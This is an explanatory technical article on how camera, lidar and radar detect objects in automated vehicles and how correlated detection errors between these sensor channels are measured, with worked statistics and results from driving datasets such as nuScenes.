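# Which detection failures camera, lidar and radar share

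## What camera, lidar and radar channels measure

An automated vehicle detects the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it with some combination of cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record light. Lidar (light detection and ranging) sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, while radar sends out radio waves and analyses the echoes. Each kind of sensing is called a modality. Developers combine modalities because one often works in conditions where another fails, and Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) give this reason in *nuScenes* for processing the data together. If one sensor misses a pedestrian, a second sensor helps only if it detects that pedestrian.

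A sensor produces a stream of numbers, which software uses to detect objects. That software is now usually a neural network trained on recordings in which people have marked the objects. A channel is a sensor together with its software, and either part can cause an error. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual output as one box per object, with a centre, a length, width and height, a heading, and a class such as car or cyclist. Some datasets add speed.

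In this example, an adult 1.7 m tall is crossing the road 40 m ahead of a car. The car has the same sensors as those that recorded nuScenes, a public collection of drives on which researchers train and test detectors.

### Camera: from light to an inferred distance

A camera records sunlight or lamplight reflected off a pedestrian as a grid of colour values. The front camera in the nuScenes dataset has 1,600 by 900 pixels and a 70° field of view, which gives a focal length of about 1,140 pixels. A pixel near the centre therefore covers about 3.5 cm at 40 m. This resolution lets the camera measure the pedestrian's direction precisely and record the clothing, limbs and outline that a network uses to recognise a person.

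It does not record distance. A small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image, so the network has to supply something that the pixels lack. Many detectors use the geometry of a pinhole camera:

distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the image

Our pedestrian is about 49 pixels tall in the image. If the network assumes a height of 1.7 m, it estimates a distance of 40 m. On KITTI, an older driving dataset, the detector in *GUPNet++* (2023) was off by an average of 8 cm for pedestrians' real height and 8 pixels for their image height. An 8 cm error changes our pedestrian's estimated distance by about 2 m. An image height eight pixels too small would put the person at 48 m, and one eight pixels too large would put them at 34 m. An 8-pixel error is probably too pessimistic for this distance, since the average includes nearer pedestrians, who look larger in the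 image, but even a one-pixel error changes the estimate by 0.8 m.

Better training reduces these errors but doesn't remove the ambiguity behind them. In *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) still call depth the dominant source of error in single-camera detection. They also found that the depth formula itself is biased. Even when every input is correct, it returns the distance to the object's nearest part instead of its centre. The gap is half the object's extent along the viewing direction, which is trivial for a pedestrian but about 6 m for a 12 m bus seen end-on.

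A network can estimate distance from cues its designers would not expect. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) pasted cars into KITTI images and varied their size and position separately. Changing only the size did not change the distance estimated by the network they tested, MonoDepth, because it relied on how high in the image the car met the road. This cue works on flat ground with a steady camera. For a camera 1.5 m above the road, an uncorrected tilt of half a degree would make a car 40 m away appear to be at 32 m or 52 m, depending on the direction of tilt, and MonoDepth corrected for tilt only partly. A fridge and a dog, neither of which appeared in the training images, came out as flat road. MonoDepth is one early network, and others may use different cues, but all of them have to get scale from something other than the single image.

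### Lidar: from a pulse to a point cloud

A lidar emits its own light, usually infrared at a wavelength near 905 nanometres. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, explain that the common pulsed type calculates distance by multiplying the speed of light by the delay, then dividing by two because the pulse travels out and back. A reflection from 40 m away arrives after about 267 billionths of a second. The nuScenes lidar measures distance with an accuracy of about 2 cm, without assuming how tall people are.

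The beam's angles at that instant give the direction, which combines with the distance to locate a point in space. One turn of the scanner produces a point cloud, which also records the strength of each point's return. That strength depends on how well the surface reflects and on how much the air absorbs or scatters. It also falls with the square of distance, so the pedestrian returns a quarter as much power at 40 m as at 20 m. Eye-safety rules limit how much makers can increase the laser's power to compensate.

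Lidar points are accurate but few. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams over 40° of elevation. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are 0.9 m apart at 40 m, so one or two cross a standing adult and leave a handful of points. The network has to group these points, classify them as a person rather than a post, and estimate how far the body extends where no beam landed. Caesar and colleagues merged successive sweeps to add points. Using ten sweeps (half a second of data) instead of one raised the mean average precision (a score explained below) of their lidar detector, PointPillars, from 21.9% to 28.8%. The average error in speed fell from 1.21 to 0.30 m/s, because a pulsed lidar obtains speed only by comparing positions over time. A rarer type of lidar, which varies the laser's frequency continuously, measures speed directly.

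### Radar: range, angle and radial speed

Automotive radar works at around 77 GHz, where the wavelength is about 4 mm. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023) describes the common design. The transmitter sends a chirp, a wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time the echo returns, the transmitter is sending at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the delay and so the range. The radar repeats the chirp many times within about a tenth of a second, and the small change from one echo to the next gives the radial speed (the speed towards or away from the sensor). Several receiving antennas pick up the same echo at slightly different moments, and those differences give the angle.

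How finely a radar separates objects depends on its hardware. Range resolution equals the speed of light divided by twice the width of the frequency sweep, so a sweep of 750 MHz separates objects 20 cm apart. The radar used for the *CARRADA Dataset* (2020) has that range resolution and also resolves 0.42 m/s in radial speed and 0.70° in angle, which is half a metre at a distance of 40 m. Srivastav and Mandal list 4° for an older radar in its near-range mode, which is 2.8 m at the same distance. At that angular resolution, a pedestrian standing still beside a parked car at the same range can merge with it into a single echo.

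The pedestrian may also disappear before the data reaches any network. A person returns a weak echo compared with a bus. To shrink the data, most radars keep only those cells whose signal exceeds the surrounding noise by a set margin, and a margin high enough to remove clutter can also discard pedestrians. In *K-Radar*, Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022) attribute much of the weakness of radar-only detection to this filtering. At the time, the best lidar detector on nuScenes had a mean average precision of 69.7%, compared with 4.9% for the best radar detector. Because the pedestrian is walking across the line of sight, their radial speed is close to zero once the radar's software has subtracted the car's own motion, so Doppler does little to distinguish them from a signpost.

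| Channel | Measures directly | Network must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour and brightness in each direction | Distance, size, heading, speed, class |
| Pulsed lidar | Distance and direction of each reflecting point, strength of the return | Which points form one object, its full extent, heading, speed, class |
| Radar | Range, horizontal angle, radial speed, strength of the echo | Extent, heading, sideways speed, class |

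Older radars give no height. 4D radar adds the elevation angle to the other three measurements.

### Four ways to be wrong

A miss, or false negative, occurs when a channel fails to report a pedestrian who is there, and a ghost, or false positive, occurs when it reports a pedestrian on an empty road. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, treats misses as the main danger because a ghost typically leads to needless braking. A channel can also put a real pedestrian in the wrong place or misclassify a real object.

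The boundaries between these errors depend on the scoring rule. Suppose the camera channel reports our pedestrian at 43 m when the true distance is 40 m. The nuScenes rule matches a report to a real object if their centres are within a set distance on the ground, and it repeats the scoring with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The report is correct under the 4 m limit, but under the 2 m limit it counts as both a miss at 40 m and a ghost at 43 m. KITTI requires the two boxes to overlap, which is stricter for anything as thin as a person. *Delving into Localization Errors for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021) shows a camera's box that fits its object tightly in the image but is a false positive in space because the depth is wrong. The number of joint misses, real objects that two or more channels miss at the same time, therefore changes with the matching distance even when the detectors stay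 the same.

All of these errors can occur in working equipment. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) links malfunctions, such as a failing laser diode, to the safety standard ISO 26262, and the performance limits of a working system, such as a lidar in fog, to ISO 21448.

### Recall and average precision

Recall is the share of real objects that a channel reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are right. For example, a lidar channel might output five boxes for a scene with four pedestrians. If three boxes each match a different pedestrian and the other two match nothing real, recall is 3/4 and precision is 3/5.

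Both figures depend on how many low-confidence boxes one accepts. Average precision (AP) removes that choice by averaging precision over all levels of recall. Going down the list, the channel finds the first two pedestrians with no ghosts, a precision of 1. It finds the third at the fourth box, a precision of 0.75, and never finds the fourth, which counts as 0. Each pedestrian is a quarter of the recall scale, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4, or 0.69. The mean of AP over object classes is called mAP. nuScenes also averages over its four matching distances and leaves out the parts where recall or precision is below 10%.

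Mao and colleagues point out that AP penalises missing a distant object about as much as missing one right in front of the car. AP also doesn't account for what another channel detected. Suppose a camera channel scores 0.69 on the same four pedestrians as the lidar channel, which also scored 0.69. The camera channel's score would be the same whether it missed the same person as the lidar channel, which is a joint miss, or a different person, in which case the two channels together would find all four.

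### Redundant and complementary channels

Two channels are redundant if each can do the same task alone, and complementary if they supply different information. The same pair can be both, depending on the task. Camera and lidar are redundant for detecting a pedestrian. They are complementary for recognising clothing or measuring distance, where one does not replace the other if it fails.

Redundancy also varies with the type of object. In 2019 Caesar and colleagues compared PointPillars, a lidar detector, with MonoDIS, a leading camera detector, and their overall scores were almost equal, at 30.5% and 30.4% mAP. The lidar detector had an AP of 59.7% for pedestrians and 1.1% for bicycles, compared with 37.0% and 24.5% for the camera detector. A lidar detector that finds almost no bicycles cannot back up a camera that misses one, whatever its average score. Part of the gap arose because MonoDIS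 was trained with extra weight on rare classes, and both detectors are long out of date.

Weast also distinguishes redundancy from independence. Sensors with overlapping views that feed one merged model are redundant but not independent, because mud on the camera can disrupt the whole model. Learned fusion, where a single network takes in all the data, is an example. He proposes two separate subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each able to drive the car. He then multiplies their failure probabilities, which is correct only if a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more likely. Error correlation is one measure of how far real channels depart from this independence.

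### The recordings behind the evidence

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from five public datasets. KITTI, from 2012, contains 1.5 hours of driving around Karlsruhe in daylight and good weather, with forward cameras and one lidar but no radar. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, with six cameras, one lidar and five radars; 19.4% of its annotated frames show rain and 11.6% night. Waymo Open offers about 230,000 labelled frames from the United States, by day and night, from five cameras and five lidars, again without radar. (Mao and colleagues list it as including rain, whereas Paek and colleagues list only overcast skies.)

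The other two datasets were made for bad weather. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) drove 10,000 km through Germany and Scandinavia with a stereo camera, two lidars, a radar and two infrared cameras. They labelled about 2,000 frames of fog and 4,000 of snow or rain, and added recordings from a fog chamber. K-Radar has 35,000 frames recorded in South Korea with a 4D radar, two lidars and four stereo cameras, by day and night, in fog, rain, sleet and snow.

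Newer sensors are much denser. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a car whose cameras produce 72.5 megapixels per frame, compared with 8.4 for nuScenes, and whose seven lidars return roughly 900,000 points, compared with 35,000. With such equipment, fewer pedestrians should be missed because too few lidar points land on them, but a van parked in front of a pedestrian still blocks the lidar.

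When annotators overlook someone, networks for camera, lidar and radar can all learn from the same omission. In nuScenes, annotators marked an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it, so a pedestrian who returned nothing to either sensor is missing from the labels, and the scoring doesn't penalize any channel for failing to detect that person. For K-Radar, annotators drew boxes mainly in the lidar point cloud and transferred them to the radar data. Srivastav and Mandal describe this kind of copying as typical for radar.

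Combining sensors that work on different physical principles removes some causes of error. Lidar needs no daylight, and radar's 4 mm waves pass through fog that scatters a laser. But all three sensors observe the same street, with the same parked vans and odd objects, and their detectors are often trained on the same labelled boxes. Researchers have begun to compare the channels object by object, and *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers about 400,000 labelled objects. They do not yet know how many of the remaining errors affect the same object at the same moment, or which conditions cause these shared errors.

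## How dependence between errors is measured, and how much it matters

Two channels err independently if a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. To check this, a researcher needs both detectors' output on the same labelled objects. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel give these counts on 10,000 objects:

| | Lidar detects | Lidar misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
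| Camera detects | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Camera misses | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The counts are invented, but all the usual measures of dependence come from a table of this kind.

### Five measures from one table

The joint-miss probability is the share of objects that both channels miss, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. The camera misses 10% of the objects and the lidar 5%, so if their errors were independent, both would miss 10% × 5% = 0.5%, or 50 objects. The joint-miss ratio is the observed 200 divided by the expected 50, which is 4. A ratio of 1 means the errors are independent, and a ratio below 1 means the channels share fewer misses than expected by chance.

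The conditional miss probability is one channel's miss rate on the objects that the other channel missed. The camera misses 10% of all objects, but it missed 200 (40%) of the 500 objects that the lidar missed. Likewise, the lidar's miss rate rises from 5% overall to 20% on the objects that the camera missed. Both rates rise by a factor of four, which equals the joint-miss ratio. This is probably the most useful measure for deciding whether to add a camera to a car that already has lidar, because the car needs the camera to detect the objects that the lidar misses. The camera's recall on those objects is 60%, compared with 90% overall.

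Covariance is the joint-miss probability minus the rate expected under independence: 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015, or 150 extra joint misses per 10,000 objects. Its size depends on how often the channels err at all, so statisticians divide it by the standard deviation of each channel's errors to get the error correlation, ρ. For an indicator that equals 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the miss rate. In the example:

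ρ = 0.015 ÷ (√(0.10 × 0.90) × √(0.05 × 0.95)) ≈ 0.23

The observed correlation of 0.23 is stronger than it looks on a scale from −1 to 1, because ρ can reach 1 only when both channels have equal miss rates. The lidar missed only 500 objects, so there can be at most 500 joint misses, and the camera would still have missed another 500 by itself. In that extreme case, the covariance is 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.045 and ρ is about 0.69, so the observed correlation is about a third of the highest possible value.

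When errors are rare, ρ can look negligible even though the joint-miss ratio is large. If two channels each miss one object in 1,000 and ρ is 0.01, both miss the same object about 11 times per million objects, compared with once if their errors were independent.

The counts also need care, because a car's sensors record the same pedestrian many times a second. A count of 200 joint misses could be 200 different people, or ten people whom both channels missed in 20 successive frames each. With 200 people, chance alone would move the count by about 14 either way. With ten, another drive might easily produce six or fourteen people. Like recall and precision, the counts also depend on how many low-confidence boxes one accepts.

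Ghosts, or detections of objects that aren't there, need a separate table, which is harder to draw up because absent objects can't be counted. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (a paper on validating the perception of automated vehicles), solve this by considering one limited area around the car. At each moment the area either contains a real object or is empty, and each sensor either reports something there or doesn't. They calculate miss rates from the moments when the area is occupied and ghost rates from those when it is empty. They assign misses and ghosts separate correlations, since a cause that hides a car from two sensors need not produce a ghost in both.

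### Errors that a shared condition explains

Two channels can share misses even when the weather is the only connection between them. Suppose half of all frames are foggy, each frame contains the same number of objects, and fog raises the camera's miss rate from 5% to 30% and the lidar's from 2% to 20%. The two sensors' errors are independent within clear frames and within foggy frames.

| | Clear | Fog | All frames |
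|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Lidar misses | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Both miss | 0.1% | 6% | 3.05% |

If misses were independent, the rates in the right-hand column would give a joint miss rate of 17.5% × 11%, or 1.9%. The actual rate is 1.6 times that. Fog causes many of the camera's misses and many of the lidar's, which concentrates them in the same frames and makes them coincide more often.

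A standard identity in probability, the law of total covariance, separates this effect from everything else:

total covariance = average covariance within conditions + covariance of the condition-specific error rates

In the example, the covariance within conditions is zero. The camera's miss rate is 12.5 percentage points below its average in clear weather and 12.5 points above it in fog, and the lidar's is 9 points below its average in clear weather and 9 points above it in fog. The covariance of those rates is 0.125 × 0.09, or 0.01125, which accounts for the whole gap between 3.05% and 1.925%.

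If the camera and lidar tend to miss the same distant pedestrians in fog, they might both miss 9% of objects there instead of 6%. The camera still misses 30% in fog and the lidar 20%, so every recall figure in the table stays the same. But the overall rate of joint misses rises from 3.05% to 4.55%, and the ratio from 1.6 to 2.4. Recall by weather therefore gives the covariance of the condition-specific rates but not the covariance within each condition. The four recall figures are compatible with any overall joint-miss rate from zero to 11%.

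Average precision is even less informative because it isn't a miss rate. The lidar channel with an AP of 0.69 on four pedestrians missed 25% of them, not 31%, because ghosts also lower AP. A drop in AP between clear weather and fog shows that a detector got worse, but a researcher can't use it in the covariance formula without knowing how much of the drop came from misses.

The result also depends on the mix of weather. If only 5% of frames are foggy and the rest of the table stays the same, joint misses fall from 3.05% to about 0.4% of objects. The correlation falls from 0.09 to 0.05, but the joint-miss ratio rises from 1.6 to 2.2, because clear frames now dominate both averages while the few foggy ones contain most of the joint misses. A ratio measured on a dataset made for bad weather therefore doesn't apply directly to a city where fog is rare, even if the detectors and the fog are identical.

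### Varying difficulty

Software engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s. Some safety-critical systems ran several versions of a program, each written by a separate team, in the hope that the teams would make different mistakes. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that even independently written versions tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. For every input they define a difficulty for each method, which is the probability that a program developed by that method fails on that input. The probability that a program from each method fails on the same input is then:

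joint failure = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance of the two difficulties

This model is the fog calculation with every input treated as its own condition. The covariance within conditions is zero because separately developed programs are assumed to fail independently on any given input. If both teams use the same method, the remaining covariance is the variance of a single difficulty across inputs. A variance can't be negative, so the programs can't fail together less often than if they were independent. They can if the teams use different methods and the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

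The same could happen with sensors. Suppose night raises a camera's miss rate from 5% to 25% but lowers a lidar's from 4% to 2%, because there is no sunlight to interfere with its receiver. If half the frames are at night and errors are independent within each half, the joint-miss ratio is 0.78. Combining sensors that work on different physical principles helps to the extent that the cases that are hard for one are easier for the other. It doesn't help with a pedestrian behind a van, who is hard for both to detect.

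Real channels may not meet the model's assumption of separate development. Camera and lidar networks trained on the same labelled boxes can have correlated errors even on a single input. The model also averages over all the programs a team might have written, whereas a car has one particular camera network and one lidar network. The model explains why shared errors are likely, but their number has to be measured.

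### What a very small correlation costs

In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) calculated how dependence between errors would affect a car with three redundant sensors. They used no measurements from real sensors. They assumed three identical lidars or radars, each of which measures 20 times a second and makes one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours. The sensors vote by majority, so the system errs when at least two of them err in the same measurement cycle.

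If the errors are independent, the system's error rate is 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ per hour, or one error in about 270 trillion years. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.00001 between each pair of sensors, the rate is seven million times as high, at about 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour, or one error in 38 million years.

The conditional probability makes the jump easier to understand. When two sensors have the same, very low error rate, ρ is almost exactly the probability that one errs given that the other has. A ρ of 0.00001 means that when one sensor errs, the other errs in the same cycle one time in 100,000. If errors were independent, the chance would be about one in 700 billion, because each cycle lasts a twentieth of a second and errors are years apart. Almost any common cause, even a rare one, occurs more often than such a coincidence.

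Berk and colleagues chose the correlation of 0.00001 for illustration, and the resulting rate of one error in 38 million years would still be excellent. Larger correlations remove most of the benefit of combining sensors. At a ρ of 0.23, the value from the table of 10,000 objects, their statistical model implies that three voting sensors make about half as many errors as one sensor alone.

The rate calculated for independent errors depends on how close in time errors must be to count as simultaneous. If errors half a second apart also counted, the window would be ten times longer and the rate about ten times higher. The rate for correlated sensors would hardly change if ρ stayed the same, because it is roughly three pairs × one sensor's error rate × ρ. The gap between the two results is therefore partly due to the short measurement cycle.

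Berk and colleagues also asked how long engineers would have to drive to show, with 95% probability, that such a system makes fewer than one error in 10 million hours. A single sensor would need 19.2 million hours without an error, or about 2,200 years. Three independent sensors would need 40 hours, because each could make an error every 20 hours and the vote would still meet the target. With a ρ of 0.0001, they would need about 5,900 hours. If the sensors always err together, they would need 19.2 million hours, the same as a single sensor.

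These figures are somewhat low because the study's Bayesian prior, a description of what the engineer believes before testing, puts extra weight on very low error rates. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, recommend a flat prior when engineers have no earlier knowledge. A flat prior would raise 19.2 million hours to about 30 million and 40 hours to about 60, so the comparison would change little.

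A much more important assumption is that the engineers already know ρ. Forty hours of driving can give evidence about each sensor's own error rate but almost none about errors that two sensors share. In their 2018 paper, Berk and colleagues repeat the exercise with a stricter target of one error in a billion hours. Testing the complete system would take about 2 billion hours, while testing three sensors with independent errors would take about 1,000. Berk and colleagues expect radar, camera and lidar errors to be only weakly dependent because the sensors measure in different ways, but they don't measure this dependence and leave it for future research.

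According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448, the safety standard for the performance limits of working systems, describes this way of reducing test distances. A manufacturer may set separate, easier targets for redundant channels if it shows that they are independent or includes their dependence in the statistics. They add that either option requires detailed knowledge of the system's internal design, because a simplified description of the design makes a shared weakness easier to overlook.

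### Why a low correlation is hard to prove

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, worked out how much evidence a manufacturer would need. They start with two channels that each fail with probability p, and the system fails only if both do. By the definition of covariance, the joint failure probability is p × p plus the covariance, and the covariance is ρ × p(1 − p). For a safe system p is very small, so 1 − p is practically 1, which leaves:

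p_system ≈ ρp + p²

Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 trials. Independent channels would fail together once in 10 billion. With a ρ of 0.01, the p² term is still one in 10 billion, but the ρp term is one in 10 million, so the channels fail together about once in 10 million trials. Making each channel fail a tenth as often reduces p² a hundredfold but ρp only tenfold. However reliable the channels become, one channel alone will fail at most 1/ρ times as often as the pair, or 100 times in this example.

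Gottschalk and colleagues apply this to fatal accidents. German roads had 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 250 million kilometres. They require an automated vehicle to be at least ten times safer and allow perception errors to cause no more than half of the remaining risk. Even with their most favourable assumptions, a direct test would need 1.5 trillion labelled frames, which would cost more than €1 trillion to label. Two independent channels would reduce that to 52 million frames. With a ρ of 0.01, the test would need 37 billion frames, which would cost nearly €29 billion to label at the same price per frame.

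To get the full benefit of redundancy, ρ has to be about as small as p itself. If the system may fail once in 10 billion trials, each channel may fail once in 100,000, and ρ must be no larger than about 0.00001. But ρ has to be estimated from a finite number of trials, N, and even when the true value is zero, the estimate scatters around it with a standard error of about 1/√N. To show that ρ is below 0.00001, the manufacturer needs a standard error smaller than that, which takes at least 10 billion trials. In general:

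trials needed ≈ z² ÷ tolerated failure probability of the system

Here z² depends on how confident the manufacturer wants to be, and Gottschalk and colleagues use values from 2.7 to 13.8. If no failure occurs, a direct test of the whole system needs 3 to 9 divided by the same tolerated probability. The two requirements are practically equal.

The mathematics hides a simple reason. Evidence that two channels rarely fail together has to come from trials in which they could have failed together, and with independent channels such a failure happens once in 10 billion trials. It is the event that a test of the whole system counts. Testing the channels separately is cheap only because it never waits for that event. (The formula for the standard error is rough when so few joint failures are expected, but counting them directly leads to the same order of magnitude.)

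Driving alone therefore can't prove that ρ is tiny, but other arguments about dependence are still possible. With importance sampling, engineers spend more of their test time in rare conditions such as fog, then weight the results by how often those conditions occur. This would estimate the covariance of the condition-specific error rates with far fewer trials. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied it to road tests, and they doubt that anyone can easily describe all the ways in which one route differs from another. The method also works only for conditions that someone has thought of. Shared failures from an unlisted cause would stay in the covariance within conditions, and finding them would take luck or a very large number of trials.

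### How strongly networks' errors are correlated

In the same paper, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to read handwritten letters or to sort tiny photographs into ten classes. When both networks in a pair learned from the same images, ρ was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs, far above 0.01. Using different network designs or starting values barely changed ρ. Training each network on different images reduced ρ to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs, but accuracy also fell, from 91% to 90% for letters and from 72% to 66% for photographs.

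For letters, a correlation of 0.71 means that both networks are wrong at once about 6.5% of the time. Each is wrong about 9% of the time, so independent errors would coincide about 0.8% of the time.

They also looked for correlation among images of similar difficulty, which corresponds to the covariance within conditions, by sorting the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. The errors remained correlated in every group. ρ was between about 0.2 and 0.5 where the networks were least certain. It was nearly 1 where they were most certain, so when one network made a confident mistake, the other almost always failed on the same image.

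A developer can also train networks to fail on different images by adding a penalty for shared failures. On images of letters, a very strong penalty brought the correlation ρ below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91% to 72%. A mild penalty lowered ρ to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the combined pair by almost one percentage point. Low correlation is therefore a poor target by itself, because networks can also become less correlated by making more errors that they don't share.

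All these networks received the same image. In an experiment that more closely resembled a car with several sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues used 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits converted to three-dimensional point clouds. They rotated each digit to five angles, flattened each view into an image, and trained one network per angle. The mean correlation between the networks' errors was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five separately trained networks given the same images of letters.

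That is a large improvement, but the errors are still far from independent. The five networks each classified between 70% and 82% of the digits correctly. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on roughly 0.1% of the digits. They were all wrong on about 3%, some thirty times as many. The penalty for shared failures no longer helped. At its strongest, it lowered the mean correlation to 0.15, but four of the five networks then got most digits wrong.

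The five "sensors" in this experiment were projections of one simulated object, so the result doesn't estimate how strongly camera, lidar and radar errors are correlated, as Gottschalk and colleagues also caution. Real sensors differ in physics as well as viewpoint, which may lower the correlation, but fog and parked vans on real streets may raise it. Real sensors are also used to find objects, whereas the networks in the experiment classified a digit that was always present. The experiment does show that separate networks with separate inputs can have strongly dependent errors even without shared weather or obstructions. For cars, a count of camera and lidar misses on the same labelled objects is much better evidence.

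### Estimating reliability without labels

Labelling is expensive, and a fleet of cars records far more data than people could annotate. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (2019), Berk, Schubert and colleagues therefore asked whether redundant sensors could be used to check one another. If two sensors report an object and a third doesn't, the third has probably missed it.

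Berk and colleagues' method records which sensors report an object at each moment in an area they all cover. Three sensors can produce eight patterns of yes and no. The method then fits a statistical model in which the actual presence of an object is unknown. This gives the miss rates, ghost rates and frequency of real objects that best explain how often each pattern occurs. In their 2018 overview, Berk and colleagues state that the method finds the correct rates without labels as long as the model adequately describes the dependence between the sensors' errors.

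That condition is hard to meet. The frequencies of the eight patterns from three sensors add up to 1, so they supply only seven independent numbers. A model with independent errors already has seven unknowns: a miss rate and a ghost rate for each sensor, and the share of moments with a real object. That leaves no numbers for estimating a correlation. Five sensors supply 31 numbers for 11 unknowns, so a model can include some dependence. But a separate correlation for every pair of sensors, for misses and again for ghosts, would add 20 unknowns and use up the 20 spare numbers.

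The errors that matter most are also invisible in such data, because a pedestrian missed by every sensor leaves the same record as an empty road. Suppose three sensors never report ghosts and each misses 10% of objects. Half of each sensor's misses are objects that none of the three can detect, and the rest are independent. Under a model that assumes independence, the undetectable objects count as empty road, and the estimated miss rate is 5.3% for each sensor. The model fits the recorded patterns perfectly, but it implies that all three sensors miss about one object in 7,000, when they actually miss one in 20. More data makes this estimate more precise without correcting it.

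Tests on real recordings have given mixed results. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) applied the method to five sensors with overlapping fields of view and compared its estimates with a reference from high-resolution lidar and human labels. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match the reference exactly. That margin is wide for a safety case, since miss rates of 2% and 6% have the same order of magnitude. The reference may also omit objects that return too little light to a lidar.

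In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) repeated the attempt with object data derived from the Waymo dataset. They first had to convert lists of detected objects into a yes or no for each area. Some of their estimates came close to the true reliabilities, but the results were not robust to changes in the procedure's parameters. They could identify the good estimates because Waymo's recordings are labelled. A manufacturer with only unlabelled fleet data could not check its choice of parameters this way.

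## Which objects camera and lidar detectors miss together

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* compares camera and lidar misses on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, about 191,000 from Waymo and about 19,000 from KITTI. On nuScenes, the two detectors missed the same 31.2% of objects. If their errors had been independent, this overlap would have been about 21%.

Each of these objects is one labelled box in one frame. The nuScenes boxes come from the 150 validation scenes, which developers keep out of training. The same parked car can appear in 40 successive frames of a scene, so the number of separate cases is far smaller than 187,544.

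### The count on nuScenes

The researchers used two detectors as released, StreamPETR for camera (55.0% mAP) and TransFusion-L for lidar (65.5% mAP). They considered that a detector had found an object if it reported a box with a confidence of at least 0.3 and an overlap of more than 0.3 with the labelled box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share, seen from above, divided by the total area they cover.

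The first four columns of figures below are the study's results. The joint-miss ratio and ρ are calculated from them.

| Distance | Both detect | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Joint-miss ratio | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 1.46 | 0.40 |
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 1.78 | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 1.50 | 0.29 |
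| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 1.32 | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 1.22 | 0.51 |

Overall, the camera detector missed 53.6% of the boxes and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same box 21.3% of the time. The two detectors shared about 18,500 more misses than that. The observed ρ is about half of 0.76, the highest value possible with these miss rates.

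Each detector was a poorer backup for the other than its overall recall suggests. The camera detector found 46% of all boxes but only 22% of those that the lidar detector missed. The lidar detector found 60% of all boxes and 42% of those that the camera detector missed. The camera detector found two-thirds of the boxes that the lidar detector missed within 10 m, but only 6% of those missed beyond 50 m.

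The two measures of dependence move in opposite directions with distance because the joint-miss ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the higher of the two miss rates. Beyond 50 m, the camera detector missed 77% of objects, so the ratio could be at most 1.30, and it reached 1.22. Within 10 m, the limit was 5.3. A low ratio at long range therefore doesn't show that the detectors' misses are independent when both miss most objects.

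Camera-only detections were most common at 10–30 m. According to the study, this is because lidar points thin out at that distance while the image still shows small objects clearly. Traffic cones, bicycles and pedestrians had the highest shares of camera-only detections.

### How much of the overlap distance explains

Both detectors miss more objects at long range, and this alone would make their misses coincide. The law of total covariance shows how much of the overlap distance explains, but the calculation requires the number of objects in each distance band. The study doesn't list those numbers, but its overall shares are averages of the shares in the four bands, weighted by the number of objects in each. The bands must therefore hold roughly 8%, 42%, 29% and 21% of the objects, from nearest to farthest.

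With those weights, differences between bands account for a little under a quarter of the covariance. The rest arises within bands. Some of it reflects distance, since 10 m and 30 m fall in the same band, but size, class and occlusion probably contribute too. Both networks were also trained on nuScenes labels, which may have given them some of the same weaknesses.

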